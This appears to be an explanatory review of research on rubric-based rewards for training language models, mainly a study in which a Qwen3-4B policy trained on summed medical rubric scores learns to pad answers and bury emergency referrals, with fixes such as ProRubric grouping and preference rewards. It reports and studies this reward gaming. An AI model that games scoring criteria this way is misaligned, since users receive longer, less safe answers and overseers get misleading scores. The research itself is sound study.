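In the bicarbonate example, a response got the dose wrong and made up for it with calculation steps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what a policy learns when training rewards such trade-offs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public dataset whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria, and scored its responses on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from practising clinicians, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

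Coverage, averaged over three training runs, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which is not to bury the referral in text. In another emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

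The sum encourages this because it rewards each criterion according to its weight, however hard it is to meet. Suppose a correct triage decision and a reminder to drink fluids each carry 5% of the weight. If the policy raises its chance of including the reminder from 20% to 100%, its expected reward rises by 0.04. Raising its chance of a correct triage decision from 50% to 60% adds only 0.005 and is much harder to learn.

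Before any training, the team checked this incentive by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and adding a needless, risky medical test did not lower it at all. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the judge's scores barely reflected the deletion.

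#### What changed the outcome

The team tested two other possible explanations, longer answers and poorly chosen weights. In another test, they changed only how the judge's verdicts on the criteria were combined. Each row for a trained model shows the average of three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
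| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness. Changing the weights didn't help either, even with no weight on formatting and duplicate criteria and a penalty for needless tests. A strong penalty for moving away from the initial policy restored appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning much. By contrast, fine-tuning on RubricHub's example responses, which its creators had selected by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The rubrics therefore seem to cause the damage only when a policy is trained to maximise their summed score.

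The row with one overall score directly tests implicit aggregation. With the same criteria and judge, asking for one score beat summing its separate verdicts by 10.7 points on appropriateness and 2.8 on coverage. The judge saw the whole rubric in both cases, since it returned all its separate verdicts in one reply, so seeing the criteria together can't explain the advantage. When giving one score, the judge may have given more weight to critical failures, or marked down padding that no criterion mentioned. The ten-point scale may also have helped by recording partial success.

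Neither method brought appropriateness back to the original model's level, and model judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the original model overall. In blind comparisons that had a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original over ProRubric 33% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it 80% of the time. Both usually chose the original over the policy trained on the sum (66% and 94% of the time, respectively).

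The effect varied by subject in a separate test on 200 prompts per subject. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The team doesn't know why writing improved. One suggestion is that a writing policy works extra material into the text instead of appending it.

#### Groups that must hold together

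ProRubric divides the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one part of the task. In medical triage, for example, one group might concern ruling out dangerous conditions and another deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A language model forms the groups before training and rewrites each as a short description. It also adds a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains.

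Scores depend on how the criteria are grouped. In the bicarbonate rubric, suppose one group contains the four criteria about calculation and patient data, and the other contains the three about dose and safety. Response A meets every criterion in the first group and response B meets every criterion in the second, so their scores stay at 0.51 and 0.49. If the criterion for the right dose is moved to the calculation group, A gets 0 and B gets 1.6/5.3 = 0.30. Grouping prevents easy criteria from making up for a critical one only if the easy criteria are in the same group as the critical one.

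In the repeated editing test, ProRubric seemed to weaken the bad incentive without removing it. Naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and a needless test now lowered it by 5.8. But deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points, so naming one item could roughly offset the loss. The policy can also still score higher by satisfying additional groups, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model.

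Putting all the criteria in one group removes compensation between groups. This version scored 36.9 on appropriateness, about the same as ProRubric, but its coverage was lower, at 33.5. One reason may be that in about two-thirds of the batches of responses to a prompt, every response got the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. Strict grouping may not be necessary, since a version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage.

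With the larger Qwen3-8B, ProRubric scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the sum. In science, though, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Part of ProRubric's benefit there probably came from better descriptions of what a good answer contains, rather than from how the scores were combined.

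### Adding an overall preference reward

A rubric covers only what its writer thought to include, so a developer could combine it with a reward model trained on overall preferences. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) compared the two rewards and their combinations on general chat prompts from RubricHub. They trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps. GPT-4.1 mini judged responses against the criteria, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a Bradley-Terry model, supplied the preference score.

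When the team trained on rubrics alone, the total rubric score kept rising, but scores on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. The team sorted the criteria into five categories, including factual reliability and communication style, and found that some categories had much more weight than others. To fix this, they gave every category equal weight, using a method much like GDPO but with categories of criteria in place of separate rewards. This kept responses shorter, with an average length of 4,496 by step 600, compared with 5,180 for ordinary rubric training.

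The table gives results on Arena-Hard v2.0. The late average covers checkpoints from steps 400 to 600, when policies often begin to exploit a reward.

| Reward | Late average | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Rubric, ordinary weighted sum | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| Rubric, standardised categories | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Preference alone | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Rubric sum plus preference | 78.1 | 79.0 |
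| Standardised categories plus preference | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| The same, with overlap removed | 79.6 | 81.2 |

On Arena-Hard, the preference reward alone beat the ordinary rubric by 9.7 points, and adding the rubric gained only about one more point. But Arena-Hard also measures overall preference, so it favours a reward of the same kind. The team didn't test preference rewards in medicine or science because it had no suitable reward model for those subjects.

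#### Removing the overlap

The rubric and preference scores overlap, so adding them counts some qualities twice. Xia and colleagues removed the overlap with a method called Cholesky whitening, which keeps only the part of the preference score that can't be predicted from the rubric scores.

With a single rubric score $a$ and a preference score $b$, both standardised, the remaining part is

$$u = \frac{b - \rho a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

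where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.6 and a response is one standard deviation above average on both. The rubric score predicts a preference score of 0.6, which leaves 0.4. Dividing by 0.8 restores a standard deviation of 1, so the response gets 0.5 for preference instead of 1. With several rubric categories, the method treats them in sequence. It removes from each category what the earlier ones predict, and puts preference last.

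Removing the overlap also changes how much each signal counts. In the example, averaging $a$ and $u$ gives $0.125a + 0.625b$, which puts five times as much weight on preference as on the rubric. The preference reward was the much stronger signal on Arena-Hard, so some of the 1.5-point gain from this step could come from relying on it more. The experiment didn't include a weighted sum with tuned weights, which would have been a useful comparison.

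Even so, the combinations did slightly better than either reward alone, which suggests that the rubric and the preference score contain partly different information. It is unclear whether the same would be true of rubrics and preferences from people, because a halo effect could influence a person who does both tasks, while the two models here judged separately.

### How closely the judges match people

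All of these rewards depend on a model's verdicts, and some criteria are easier to judge than others. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, counting each by its weight. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. A rubric that looks precise can therefore still rely on the judge's general impression for its vaguer criteria.

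*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians using more than 29,000 verdicts on medical criteria. The model's agreement with individual physicians, measured by a balanced F1 score where 1 is perfect, was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The model therefore matched a physician's verdicts nearly as well as another physician did, but physicians often disagreed with each other. The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57.

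Models' overall verdicts can be even less consistent. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared science answers from the original model with those from the policy trained on the rubric sum. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original model 1% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 90% of the time. Both had the same instructions, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions by changing the judge.

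Comparisons between rubrics and overall verdicts are hard to interpret when different models do the judging. In *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), an overall verdict matched the preferred response in 79% of HelpSteer pairs, while scores on separate general criteria matched it in 62%. But GPT-5.5 gave the overall verdicts, and a much smaller Qwen model judged the criteria. *ExecRubrics* also used language models to turn the criteria into Python functions, the best of which matched the preferred response in 75% of pairs without a model judge. These functions can include exceptions, such as a penalty for recommending amoxicillin to a patient allergic to penicillin. They may also be easy to exploit in training, since a policy could learn to trigger the checks without giving a better answer.

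### Rubrics in developers' training methods

Papers by company researchers give some detail on how developers use rubrics, but the methods they describe aren't necessarily used to train released assistants. OpenAI's rule-based rewards method from 2024, for example, combines specific safety criteria with overall preferences about helpfulness.

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a method from Huawei that uses rubrics to choose preference pairs for a model that answers questions about images. They built a pool of 300,000 prompts, each with a rubric that separates essential criteria from additional ones and gives every criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A model judge scores each criterion three times as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team takes the median.

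The method scores responses with a weighted sum, but a high total isn't enough for a response to be preferred. The preferred response must get full credit on all its essential criteria, except that one may get partial credit. The rejected response must fail at least one essential criterion or get partial credit on two, and the totals must differ by a minimum margin. These rules prevent a response with a serious error from being preferred because it earned points for minor details, as response A did in the bicarbonate example.

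Yu and colleagues tested the rubric method on three benchmarks of questions about diagrams, charts and reasoning. The average score rose from 81.1 to 82.7. When they instead chose pairs by whether the final answer was right, the average fell to 75.8. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and the rubrics include intermediate steps. On a broader internal benchmark, the rubric method raised the score from 59.5 to 61.0.
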